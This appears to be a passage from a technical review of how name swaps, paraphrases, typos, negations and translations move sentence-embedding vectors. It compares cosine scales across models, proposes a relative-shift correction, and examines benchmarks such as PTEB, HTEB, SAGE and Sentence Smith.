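This is because models differ in the cosine they give to unrelated texts. A user of gte-large complained in a forum thread, *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, that any two texts scored 0.75 or more. A sentence about someone telling their name scored 0.79 against a string of random letters. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold reported a score of 0.79 between "armadillo" and "read" with another model.

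The E5 models normally produce high cosines. The model card, *e5 large*, gives a typical range of 0.7 to 1.0 and attributes it to a training temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, if the true partner's cosine is 0.1 higher than another candidate's, the InfoNCE loss gives it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight. At a temperature of 0.05, the same difference gives it only e², or about 7, times as much. A low temperature therefore lets the model reach a low loss while keeping all its cosines in a narrow band.

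Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the cosines of six models with human ratings of the same sentence pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 when the cosine came from all-mpnet-base-v2 or two similar models, but about 0.2 when it came from e5-base or gte-base. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, and much of their disagreement came from differences in scale. After Tacheny fitted an increasing curve to convert each model's cosines to the human rating scale, the average gap between two models' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to less than 0.08.

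Applying an increasing curve to the scores never changes which of two pairs scores higher, and the AUC depends only on that order. The triplet results can therefore be compared across models in a way that the swap cosines can't.

### Relative shift

A simple correction is to divide the movement caused by the edit by the typical gap between unrelated texts under the same model:

relative shift = (1 − cosine of original and edited text) / (1 − cosine of unrelated texts).

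The shift in an embedding can be measured relative to the distance between unrelated texts. It is 0 if the edit leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 1 if the edited text is as far from the original as an unrelated text would be. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, made a similar correction when they tested 60 models on slightly edited sentences, normalising each cosine by the model's average over 250,000 random pairs.

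The film experiment compares two renamed versions with each other rather than a renamed version with its original. Since the original names are as arbitrary as the new ones, the average cosine should be about the same, and it can replace the cosine in the numerator. For the denominator, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives the average cosine of random pairs for 19 models. Three of them match models in the film experiment, assuming that the E5 versions behave alike. The forum thread gives a rough value for gte-large.

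| Model | Swap cosine, films | Cosine of unrelated texts | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.706 | 0.018 | 0.30 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.918 | 0.696 | 0.27 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.774 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| gte-large | 0.948 | about 0.75 to 0.79 | about 0.21 to 0.25 |

Before the correction, a change of names seems to move all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings almost six times as far as gte-large embeddings (0.294 against 0.052). After the correction, it moves them less than one and a half times as far. The correction also removes the apparent robustness of e5-large-v2, which comes out slightly more sensitive to names than all-mpnet-base-v2.

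Relative shift is also the share of the embeddings' total spread that comes from the choice of names, about 23 per cent for all-mpnet-base-v2. Let m be the average vector of all possible renamings of one text. Two renamings chosen independently have an expected dot product of ‖m‖². Every vector has length 1, so the average squared distance of a renaming from m is 1 − ‖m‖², which is one minus the swap cosine. By the same reasoning, one minus the cosine of unrelated texts is the total spread, meaning the average squared distance of all texts from the centre of the whole collection.

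The ratio compares squared distances, so it understates the straight-line distance. The square root of 0.23 is 0.48, so two renamings of the same film summary are almost half as far apart as two unrelated texts. That is a large shift for an edit that doesn't change the plot, and the second premise holds for these models.

The baseline is the weak point in the calculation because Parupudi's random pairs come from collections of short sentences, such as captions and questions. Summaries of different films resemble each other in style and length even when their plots differ, so the average cosine between them is probably higher. If it were 0.2 under all-mpnet-base-v2, the relative shift would be 0.28 instead of 0.23. This average is the proper baseline, and a researcher who has already embedded the summaries can compute it with almost no extra work.

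Relative shift is also less reliable when the baseline is very high. Parupudi found an average similarity of 0.996 between random sentences for GPT-2, a text-generating model not trained for similarity. The denominator is then 0.004, so a rounding error in the third decimal place can change the result by an eighth or more. Relative shift works best for models trained to produce embeddings.

### Newer models and other languages

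None of the 19 models is newer than 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how embedding models from 2025 and 2026 respond to names, and the later evidence is indirect.

Kong's audit of November 2026 is the closest to a repeat. It combines 33 professions, 120 pairs of first names and 14 profile templates into 55,440 swaps. In one swap, changing Neha to Jasmine in a short profile raises the profile's score for the query "Who is an experienced doctor?" from 2.47 to 2.72, about 10 per cent. But the search model, ColBERTv2, is several years old, and the audit measures changes in its token-by-token score, not shifts in embeddings. The swaps also reuse the same 60 names, so they amount to far fewer than 55,440 independent tests.

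The SemEval-2026 competition is a more natural test than the 50 triplets because nobody arranged the names to conflict with the plot. Hatzel and colleagues collected human judgements on more than 1,000 sets of three story summaries. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, entered a system that replaces names with placeholders such as "Character_A" before embedding the stories. If names often misled the models, this should have helped all four they tried. It raised the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.6650 to 0.6925 but lowered the scores of the other three.

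All eight scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test set of 400 items, so the gain for all-mpnet-base-v2 would be 11 stories. Tran and Dinh had also trained their models further on story comparisons, which may already have taught the models to rely less on names. Still, the result fits the suspicion that names change the outcome of far fewer comparisons in an ordinary collection than in triplets written so that names and plot point to different matches.

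There is even less evidence for languages other than English. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested several multilingual models, but only on English texts. Names in Russian or Finnish take case endings, so a program that swaps names would have to inflect each new one correctly. Otherwise, the test would measure the effect of bad grammar along with the effect of the name.

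## How typos, synonyms and paraphrases move an embedding

Names are an unusual kind of word, so other edits may not shift embeddings as much as name swaps do. In *Similarity, Transformation and the Newly Found Invariance of Influence Functions*, Liu and Penn tested changes to grammar that kept all the names and nearly all the other words. They put each of 50 short factual sentences, such as "Alexander conquered Persia", into four other grammatical forms and compared the all-mpnet-base-v2 embedding of each new form with that of the original. The median cosine was 0.937 for the passive, 0.908 for the pattern "It was Persia that Alexander conquered", 0.899 for "Conquered Persia, Alexander did" and 0.886 for "Persia, Alexander conquered".

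Taking 0.016 as the cosine of unrelated texts under this model, the relative shift ranges from about 0.06 for the passive to 0.12 for the last form. Changing the names in film summaries gave 0.23, so rearranging a short sentence produces between a quarter and a half of that shift. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because all 50 sentences are about famous people and their achievements, and two such sentences should have a cosine well above 0.016. A small shift is reasonable, since the new forms change the emphasis and "Persia, Alexander conquered" sounds odd in modern English.

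### Paraphrasing a benchmark

A paraphrase changes both words and grammar. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) measured how paraphrasing affects scores on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the standard collection of tests for embedding models. Developers tune their models on these tests, and some of the texts may have leaked into training data. In PTEB, a language model rewrites the texts during testing, so no embedding model can have seen the new versions.

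Frank and Afli first chose a language model to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. They tested three open models on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity, and Gemma 3 27B's ratings were closest to the human ones. Gemma then rated paraphrases written by all three models. Its own paraphrases scored 4.26 out of 5 for similarity of meaning, slightly below the 4.39 and 4.44 of the other two, but they changed more of the wording. Word edits came to 81 per cent of the length of the longer text, compared with 63 and 55 per cent. Frank and Afli wanted thorough rewording, so they chose Gemma to write the paraphrases too. Gemma had rated its own paraphrases, but three other language models gave the same paraphrases scores between 4.22 and 4.68.

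People's ratings of paraphrases in eight languages averaged 4.05, with language averages from 3.34 for Hausa to 4.43 for Arabic. English was not among the eight, so the only evidence that the English paraphrases keep their meaning comes from language models.

The whole benchmark covers 20 datasets and 25 languages, and Frank and Afli ran it with six different random seeds. Nine of the datasets contain English sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The score is the rank correlation between a model's cosine similarities and those ratings, multiplied by 100. The ratings stay the same after paraphrasing. Across five embedding models, the average score fell by 3.9 points. The score of all-mpnet-base-v2 dropped from 80.35 to 75.39, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the best of the five on the original texts, dropped from 84.90 to 79.87.

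The effect varied widely by dataset. Scores fell by an average of 10.47 points on STS12 but rose by 0.53 on STS22, which contains news articles. Frank and Afli suggest that long texts withstand rewording better because each word matters less among the 461 words of an average STS22 text than among the ten or so in most of the other datasets. Length may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the large loss on STS12, whose sentences average 10.9 words, because STS13's sentences are even shorter, at 8.9 words, and scores there fell by only 1.83 points. The rise on STS22 also comes mostly from one model, EmbeddingGemma. The other four lost about 0.6 points on average.

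Larger models were not more robust to paraphrasing. The Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.23 points, while the 4-billion version lost 5.54 and the 8-billion version lost 5.03. The two larger versions still scored higher than the smallest after paraphrasing because they had started higher.

### Eight ways to rewrite a text

Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, extended the method to eight kinds of edit. Three change the wording or style, three the length, and two the language. Gemma again did the rewriting, and the table shows its versions of "A man is singing and playing a guitar." People rated each edit from 1 to 5 for how well it made the intended change while keeping the meaning. The last column gives the average change in benchmark score for three embedding models: all-mpnet-base-v2, a small model from Jina, and the 8-billion-parameter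 Qwen3.

| Edit | Example | Human rating | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Someone is performing music by both vocalizing and strumming a guitar." | 4.07 | −3.95 |
| Translate into another language and back | "A man sings and plays guitar." | 4.10 | −2.96 |
| Switch between formal and informal | "An individual is vocalizing musical notes…" | 3.95 | −5.85 |
| Expand | a long paragraph that imagines a city square and a tavern | 4.36 | −3.90 |
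| Summarise | "Man sings with guitar." | 3.87 | −6.36 |
| Expand, then summarise | adds "sharing stories through sound in a peaceful moment" | 3.83 | −6.16 |
| Translate all texts into the same language | "Ein Mann singt und spielt Gitarre." | 4.28 | −11.34 |
| Translate each text into its own random language | as above, but the sentence it is compared with is in Spanish | 4.28 | −16.53 |

Three people rated each of 100 edited texts per kind of edit. Each person answered one question about quality and one about fluency, for 4,800 ratings in all. The two kinds of translation share one rating because the raters saw single sentences.

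Frank and Afli tested 16 models, 11 of them on English data. Over 19 English datasets, the average score of those 11 fell by 8.4 points, from 69.73 to 61.32. Much of this drop comes from translation, which lowered the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 by more than 30 points. A model trained on English can't be expected to handle Turkish or Arabic, and Frank and Afli advise leaving translation out when a system will only receive English. Without translation, the average drop is 4.6 points, close to the PTEB result. The models also have different weaknesses. Changes of length lowered most models' scores by between 4 and 6 points, but lowered Llama-Nemotron-8B's by only 0.68.

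Across 14 versions of three model families, from 80 million to 27 billion parameters, the gap between original and edited texts stayed at around five points in most cases. But larger versions lost less after translation, so size seems to help more with unfamiliar languages than with unfamiliar wording.

In both benchmarks, scores fell more on English datasets than on those in other languages. In PTEB, Frank and Afli suspected that models had overfitted to the English tests and relied on shortcuts in the wording. HTEB's results allow a partial check because MTEB records which models trained on which datasets. English scores fell by an average of 8.35 points where a model was known to have trained on the dataset and 8.84 where it had no known overlap. Known exposure to the test data therefore doesn't explain the larger drop in English, although the records could miss some exposure.

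How much a score drops also depends on the program that does the rewriting. When Frank and Afli replaced Gemma with a version of Qwen3, the loss from summarising fell from 6.36 points to 1.32. Qwen3's summaries kept 63 per cent of the original word count and Gemma's only 37 per cent. PTEB showed a similar pattern for paraphrases. On one similarity dataset, four of the five embedding models lost the most points with Gemma, which reworded the text most thoroughly. A claim that paraphrasing lowers a score by four points is therefore incomplete without a measure of how much of the text changed.

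### A falling score and a moving vector

PTEB and HTEB mainly report benchmark scores, while the second premise of the argument is about vectors. A drop in score doesn't measure how far the vectors moved, since either can occur without the other.

Vectors can move a long way without changing the score. Suppose that translating texts into German turns all their vectors through the same rotation Q. Then (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v, so any two translated texts are as similar as their originals, and a benchmark that translates everything would show no loss. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but the difference between the last two rows of the table fits the idea. Scores fell by 11.34 points when all texts were translated into one language and by 16.53 when each was translated into its own, because a shift shared by texts in one language no longer cancels out. Comparing texts across languages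 is also harder in itself, so this effect may explain only part of the difference.

A rank correlation can also fall sharply when cosines change only slightly. For example, if people rate three sentence pairs 3, 4 and 5, and the pairs have cosines of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the rank correlation is 1. If an edit raises the first cosine by 0.02 and lowers the last by 0.02, the order reverses and the correlation becomes −1.

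Scores sometimes even rise, as when EmbeddingGemma gained 5.99 points on STS13 after the paraphrasing, which replaced most of the words and must have moved the vectors. A score may also fall because the edit changed the correct answer, even if the model made no error. The benchmarks' clustering and classification scores don't measure how much the output changed either, because they compare it with the correct labels rather than with the output for the unedited text.

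HTEB includes one direct measurement of movement. For each text that people had rated, Frank and Afli computed one minus the cosine between the original and edited versions under the Jina model, and correlated this with the rating. If embeddings moved only when an edit damaged the meaning, the correlation would be strongly negative. For most of the edits it was about −0.20, so the ratings account for roughly 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation in movement when both are ranked. The correlation was −0.47 for translating into another language and back, and +0.03 for expanding and then summarising. The correlation for back-translation may be stronger partly because 5.5 per cent of the back-translations were identical to the original, so their embeddings didn't move.

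Frank and Afli read this as evidence that embeddings shift substantially even when people find an edit faithful. This is probably true, but a correlation of −0.20 is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Most ratings were high, averaging 4.09 out of 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The raters also judged two things together, whether the edit did what it was supposed to do and whether it kept the meaning. A paraphrase that barely changes the text could lose marks for the first while its vector hardly moves, which would push the correlation towards zero.

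They also conclude from the same result that poor edits are not the main reason for the lower benchmark scores. The correlation doesn't directly support this, because it involves movement rather than scores. A smaller study in HTEB is better evidence. Each person rated the similarity of original and edited sentence pairs, shuffled together, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings for the two versions of a pair differed by an average of 0.65 points after paraphrasing, 0.41 after expanding and summarising, and 0.45 after translation, and at least 88 per cent of pairs stayed within one point. The same people's ratings of the unedited pairs differed from the dataset's official ratings by about 0.8 to 1.0, so the edits changed perceived similarity by less than the normal disagreement between groups of raters. Most of the official ratings can still be used as correct answers, and most of the loss in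 score probably comes from the embedding models.

### Harmless edits against harmful ones

Low sensitivity to harmless edits is useful only if the embedding model still responds to edits that change the meaning. A model that gave every text the same vector would be unaffected by any edit, but it would also be useless. The relative shift compares the effect of an edit with that of substituting a completely different text. This is enough for sorting documents into broad groups, but finer distinctions require a comparison with an edit of similar size that changes the meaning.

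In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) turned this idea into a test. They took scientific articles, news stories and US bills, each with a summary, and made several damaged copies of every document. Some copies had only surface damage, and others had a changed meaning by the researchers' standard. The document should be closest to the copies with surface damage, then to its summary, then to the copies with a changed meaning. The table shows each model's score for this ordering, from 0 to 1, and how well the model clustered undamaged texts from MTEB into known categories.

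| Model or measure | Correct ordering | Clustering of undamaged texts |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 | 0.387 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.229 | 0.397 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.070 | 0.396 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 | 0.483 |
| Levenshtein ratio (counts character edits) | 0.333 | 0.140 |

On these figures, the best embedding model does slightly worse than a formula that counts changed characters without regard to meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scores lowest on the ordering and highest on clustering, another sign that good results on clean text and stability under edits are separate qualities.

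The scores are hard to interpret, however, because the paper defines them in two ways. In the main text, the score is the share of documents for which all three comparisons come out right, while in the appendix it is the average of three separate percentages. The second definition seems more likely, because several scores on individual collections, each with thousands of documents, lie within 0.002 of one third. An average would be that close to one third if one comparison came out right for almost every document and the other two for almost none. If the score is an average, 0.319 does not mean that the Gemini model fails on two documents out of three, although the paper's discussion implies that it does.

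The choice of edits is a bigger problem. The main text mentions typos and synonyms as harmless edits, and negation and altered facts as harmful ones, but the appendix lists different edits. Its harmless edits put random letters in capitals, delete every tenth character, or replace each e, i, a and o with a digit, so that "relative" becomes "r3l4t1v3". People can read the result with some effort, but the damage is much heavier than ordinary typos and breaks most words into unfamiliar fragments. The harmful edits it names shuffle the document's sentences or all of its words. A news story with shuffled sentences is confusing but still about the same event. For grouping articles by topic, the shuffled copy should stay close to the original, yet a model that keeps it close loses points in SAGE. It is reasonable to require that harmless edits move a text less than harmful ones, but these scores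 are weak evidence of how well the models meet that requirement.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) used edits that change the meaning much more clearly. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph by a fixed rule, and generates a new sentence from it. One rule adds a negation and another swaps two participants, so that "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". The other three rules replace a word with its opposite, replace a word with a more general term, and remove a detail. Li and colleagues kept only the new sentences that a second program classed as contradicting the original with more than 90 per cent confidence. Two people examined 200 of the results and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98 per cent of them.

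Each test item has an original sentence, a true paraphrase and an altered sentence. In one item, the original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", and the altered sentence only changes "need" to "don't need". The paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", means the same as the original but shares few words with it. A model fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it places the paraphrase.

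Across 29 embedding models, a harmless rewording sometimes moved the vector at least as far as an edit that changed the meaning. This happened in 31 per cent of cases when the program had inserted an opposite, 29 per cent when it had added a negation, 21 per cent when it had swapped roles, 10 per cent when it had left out a detail and 9 per cent when it had used a more general term.

Like the AUC for the story triplets, these percentages depend only on which of two cosines is larger, so differences in scale between models don't distort them.

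The wording of the paraphrases strongly affects the results. Li and colleagues used one collection in which paraphrases reuse most of the original's words and another, written by ChatGPT, in which they don't. They combined two measures of success into a score from 0 to 1. Between the first collection and the second, all-mpnet-base-v2 fell from 0.90 to 0.69. The best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and the weakest on the second collection fell from 0.89 to 0.34. Both collections used the same rules for altering the meaning. The models seem to detect a negation when little else has changed, but a thorough rewording can move the vector as far as a negation does.

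Name swaps in the story triplets had a similar effect, but the models failed in most of those comparisons rather than a minority. One reason may be that the Sentence Smith paraphrases usually keep the names, as in the Warren example.

Whether these failures matter again depends on the task. A program that groups reviews by subject should keep "The battery lasts all day" and "The battery doesn't last all day" together. For this task, insensitivity to negation is harmless or even helpful, and strong sensitivity to rewording is the bigger problem. A program that separates praise from complaint has to tell the two sentences apart, so it needs the same embeddings to be more sensitive to negation than to rewording.

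### Some texts are far more fragile than others

All the figures so far are averages or medians over many texts, and individual texts can differ widely. In Liu and Penn's small sample, moving the object to the front, as in "Persia, Alexander conquered", gave cosines with the original that ranged from 0.73 for one sentence to 0.95 for another. Measured by the shortfall from 1, the first sentence moved more than five times as far as the second, although the grammatical change was the same.

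Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, tried to predict which texts are fragile without editing them. They compute two vectors for each text, one from the first layer of a language model and one from the last, and look at how the distances between neighbouring texts change on the way. For a text p and a neighbour q, γ is the distance at the last layer divided by the distance at the first. The fragility score of p is the average, over its neighbours, of

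γ³ + 1/γ³.

If the network leaves a distance unchanged, γ is 1 and the pair contributes 2, the smallest possible value. If it doubles or halves the distance, the pair contributes 8 + 0.125, or about 8.1. A high score therefore means that the text lies in a region that the network stretches or squashes.

Cheng and colleagues then took the 1 per cent of texts with the lowest scores and the 1 per cent with the highest, and made small deletions, insertions and swaps in both groups, keeping the number of edits equal. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the average cosine between original and edited text under BERT was 0.991 for the stable group and 0.871 for the fragile one, a shortfall from 1 about 14 times as large. Under ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the cosines were 0.996 and 0.828, and the fragile group's shortfall was more than 40 times as large. Embeddings from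 RoBERTa, another relative, moved much less in absolute terms, with cosines of 0.999 and 0.990.

The gap also appeared when two existing programs made the edits, using methods that include synonym swaps. One of them gave cosines of 0.998 and 0.977 for GPT-2 on the same reviews. Simpler ways of predicting fragility worked less well. When texts in SST-2 were ranked by the size of their embeddings, those predicted to be fragile moved slightly less than those predicted to be stable.

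These results come from general language models, none of which were trained to produce sentence embeddings. Such training pulls texts with similar meanings together and might smooth out some of the fragile regions or create new ones. The comparison also covers only the two extremes of the ranking, so it shows how wide the range is but not how a typical text behaves. Length could also matter, because the same number of edits changes a larger share of a short sentence.

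Even so, the range is wide enough that the average shift is a poor guide to what happens in a collection. Two models could have the same average shift if one moves every document slightly and the other moves a few documents far and leaves most in place. With k-means, the small shifts would mainly risk reassigning documents already near a cluster boundary, while the large ones could move a document from the middle of its cluster into another.

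## Why a few words can move the whole vector

Changing the names in a film summary alters perhaps 7 to 14 per cent of its words, yet two renamed copies are almost half as far apart as two unrelated texts. Averaging the token vectors doesn't obviously explain this on its own, because it gives a full stop and the heroine's name equal weight. *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026) tries to correct this weakness.

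### The pooling calculation

Suppose the names supply a share p of the pooled vector and the other words supply 1 − p. Let r be the direction of the other words, a the direction of the old names and b the direction of the new ones. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The original vector is (1 − p)r + pa and the edited one is (1 − p)r + pb. Only the r parts contribute to their dot product, which is (1 − p)², and each vector has a squared length of (1 − p)² + p². Therefore

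cosine = (1 − p)² / ((1 − p)² + p²).

With p = 0.07, the formula gives a similarity of 0.8649 / 0.8698, or 0.994. The measured average for all-mpnet-base-v2 was 0.774. The formula gives that value only if p is about 0.35, which means the names would have to supply about a third of the vector.

The formula treats the other words as a block with one direction. The opposite extreme is to assume that every word has its own direction, at right angles to all the rest. The other words then partly cancel out in the average, and the cosine after a swap is 1 − p. The table compares the two assumptions with the measurements, including the one for the short physician text under paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2.

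| Text | Share of words changed | Cosine if the other words share a direction | Cosine if every word has its own | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film summary, each name once | 7% | 0.994 | 0.93 | 0.774 |
| Film summary, each name twice | 14% | 0.974 | 0.86 | 0.774 |
| Physician text, one name | 5% | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Repetition could explain the gap for film summaries. The vectors for two mentions of Elena point the same way, so they add up, while those for different words cancel out. With 8.2 names mentioned twice each among 117 words, and no other word repeated, the cosine falls to about 0.75. Real summaries also repeat "the" and "her", which would raise the cosine again. The physician text mentions the name only once, so repetition can't explain the result there.

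The control experiment is a better guide to whether names are special. Replacing verbs and common nouns gave a cosine of about 0.90, after a rough adjustment for the number of words changed. The formula gives that value when p = 0.25, which is also well above the 14 per cent of words involved. So the simple calculation underestimates the effect of replacing any word, and replacing names has an additional effect.

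### What the calculation leaves out

The right angles are a simplification. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found that a model's embeddings all contain nearly the same mean vector. Edits leave this shared part nearly unchanged, which raises the cosine. After subtracting it, the cosine is approximately 1 minus the relative shift. For e5-large-v2, subtracting the mean lowers the swap cosine from 0.918 to 0.73 and raises the share that the names would need from 0.23 to 0.38. For all-mpnet-base-v2, it barely changes the cosine, so the share stays at about 0.35.

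A more serious omission is context. The formula keeps r fixed, but in a transformer the name also affects the vectors of the words around it. If names make up 14 per cent of the tokens, and a fraction c of every other token's vector also comes from the names, their total share is 0.14 + 0.86c. This reaches 0.35 when c is about 0.24, so no further explanation would be needed if about a quarter of the vectors for words like "doctor" and "patient" came from the doctor's name.

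*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) describes how to estimate such fractions from gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input token affects a later vector. The method converts the gradients into shares that add up to 1. A simpler, more direct experiment would be to replace only the name's final token vectors with those from the edited text, keep the other tokens' vectors from the original, and average them all. The difference between this average and the ordinary embedding of the edited text would be the effect of context. Nobody seems to have published this test for name swaps.

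With last-token pooling, the averaging formula doesn't apply. Unless the name is the last word, it can affect the embedding only by changing the last token's vector through context.

### Names in pieces

A tokeniser that splits a name into several tokens gives it more weight in the average. If the physician's name takes three tokens, it supplies 3 of 21 tokens, or 14 per cent instead of 5. How far this can lower the cosine depends on how the token vectors are arranged. On the single-block formula, the cosine falls only to 0.973. If the three pieces point the same way while every other word has its own direction, it falls to 18 / (18 + 9), or 0.67, which is below the measured 0.75.

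*Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that common tokenisers may split rarer words more often, breaking names from under-represented groups into fragments. These fragments also occur in unrelated words, so the network has to use context to identify them as parts of a name.

The available evidence on embeddings is thin and doesn't clearly point to the splitting of names into tokens as the main cause. In the physician text, Timothy and Luis had the lowest cosine of any pair of names (0.64), and Vishwanathan and Yashraj had the highest (0.87). A tokeniser is much more likely to split the two Indian names, so if splitting were the main cause, their cosine should be lower. But their shared origin may have raised it, and this comparison covers only two pairs.

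*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) isolates the effect of splitting a character string into several tokens in models that generate text. It compares strings that barely made it into a tokeniser's vocabulary with strings that barely missed it. The models gave a string significantly more probability when it was a single token than when it was split, and the gap grew during training. This is good causal evidence about the probability of a string, but not about the position of a text's embedding.

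A similar test for embeddings would compare names of equal frequency and origin that differ in number of tokens. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), a study of bias in language models, provides suitable data. It counted the tokens in 5,748 first names from US voter files, using the tokenisers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

### Why training would favour names

In contrastive training, a rare name is a strong clue to which text in the batch is the true partner. Suppose two paired Reddit comments both mention a surname that occurs in one text in 100,000. The chance that at least one of the other 1,023 candidates contains it is about 1 per cent, whereas a verb that occurs in one text in ten would appear in about a hundred of them. Giving the surname more weight lowers the loss because it raises the similarity of the true pair and leaves the similarity of almost all the other pairs unchanged.

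Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, tested the general version of this idea. They define a word's information gain as the difference between the distribution of words in sentences that contain it and the distribution of words overall:

KL(w) = Σᵤ P(u | w) log ( P(u | w) / P(u) ).

Knowing that a sentence contains "the" barely helps predict its other words, so the information gain is small, whereas knowing that it contains "NLP" (natural language processing) helps much more. In contrastive training, a sentence's true partner tends to contain words that go with a given word in the sentence, while a wrong candidate contains words at random. Kurita and colleagues therefore argue that the training amounts to telling these two word distributions apart. Their proof uses the dot product instead of the cosine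 and ignores how context affects token vectors.

They then measured the weight of each word in 3,000 sentences, using a method that adds up gradients as the input changes from blank padding to the real words. Information gain explained 0.6 per cent of the variation in word weights in MPNet and 21.6 per cent in all-mpnet-base-v2, which was built from MPNet. In BERT, with the start marker's vector as the sentence embedding, it explained 0.0 per cent before contrastive training and between 30.8 and 32.4 per cent in three contrastively trained versions.

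BERT with averaging was the exception. Information gain explained 24.4 per cent of its word weights before the training that produced Sentence-BERT and 22.9 per cent after it, although the slope of the relationship doubled. Some preference for informative words can therefore exist before this training.

The result makes the training explanation credible, but it leaves almost four fifths of the variation in all-mpnet-base-v2 unexplained. Kurita and colleagues also didn't analyse names separately. In a sample of 3,000 sentences, any word that occurs only once has a high information gain, because its estimated distribution covers just the words of that sentence. The finding may therefore be mostly about rare words, which include many names but not common ones like Michael.

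Two models from the name experiments, all-mpnet-base-v2 and multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1, both start from MPNet, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect of training data. Developers trained the second for question answering, where a question and its answer usually mention the same person or thing. In Manchanda and Shivaswamy's story of the injured bird, all-mpnet-base-v2 gave the original a cosine of 0.755 with the same plot under a new name and 0.778 with a different plot under the old name. The question-answering model gave 0.694 and 0.854, a gap about seven times as large. It also did worse on the 50 triplets, with an AUC of 0.038 against 0.233. These results fit the training explanation, though the two training runs may have differed in other ways too.

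### Participants count for more than actions

Names also tend to be the subjects and objects of sentences, and these positions matter to the embedding. For *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) built 256 sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes" from every combination of two articles, eight nouns, two adverbs, four verbs and two punctuation marks. They compared all 32,640 pairs and used a regression to estimate how much each shared word raised the cosine similarity, in standard deviations.

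| Shared element | all-mpnet-base-v2 | BERT, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Punctuation | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article | 0.07 | 0.37 |

In all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing a subject counted about three times as much as sharing a verb. The choice of words could explain part of this, since a cat and a planet are arguably further apart in meaning than stopping and vanishing. The subject also counted most in BERT, by a ratio of 2.2. But in sentences with an object, such as "The dog quickly chases the cat", the subject and verb counted about equally in BERT, while the subject counted twice as much as the verb in all-mpnet-base-v2. Nikolaev and Padó repeated the experiments with other words and got similar results.

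Who did what to whom hardly affected similarity. Sharing a subject and object raised the similarity of two sentences by 2.98 standard deviations, and sharing the same two nouns in reversed roles raised it by 2.85. Long descriptions such as "that my brother saw yesterday" also had relatively little effect on the model's similarity scores. In sentences with such descriptions, sharing both participants raised similarity by 2.14, while sharing the description raised it by 1.01. In BERT, the description had more effect than the participants. If personal names affect the model's embeddings as these participant nouns do, replacing a name in a story changes the words that the embedding depends on most.

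These experiments used common nouns in short artificial sentences. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary English prose that included names. They broke down the token vectors of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 into 64 recurring components and traced each component's contribution to the average. One component responded mainly to surnames such as Wheeler and Crosby. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence embedding, and punctuation contributed far less. But these are totals for each word class, and a class can score high because its words are common, so the ranking doesn't show that a single proper noun outweighs a single verb.

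Names also leave a recoverable trace in the finished vector. *FLiP* (2026) extracts keywords from sentence embeddings, including embeddings of spoken English. For the sentence "Eisen was born in Brooklyn New York and was raised on Staten ...", the ten strongest keywords included every word of the three place names. "Brooklyn" was the only place-name word in the top five, which also included "born", "raised", "was" and "in".

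A few words can also dominate a comparison between two texts. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) divided the similarity score of an MPNet-based model among pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. Across 1,000 examples, the strongest 5 per cent of pairs accounted for an average of 77 per cent of the score. The standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so the share in any one example can be far from this average.

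### Vocabulary against subject

*From Semantics to Style* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) opens with two pairs of sentences. The sentences in one pair differ in vocabulary, and those in the other differ in subject. People would see the change of subject as the change in meaning, but the embedding model's similarity score responds more to the vocabulary. Nikolaev and Padó's result can still hold, because it compares the weights of individual words, and many changed words can together outweigh a changed subject. A name swap changes both the vocabulary and the subject.

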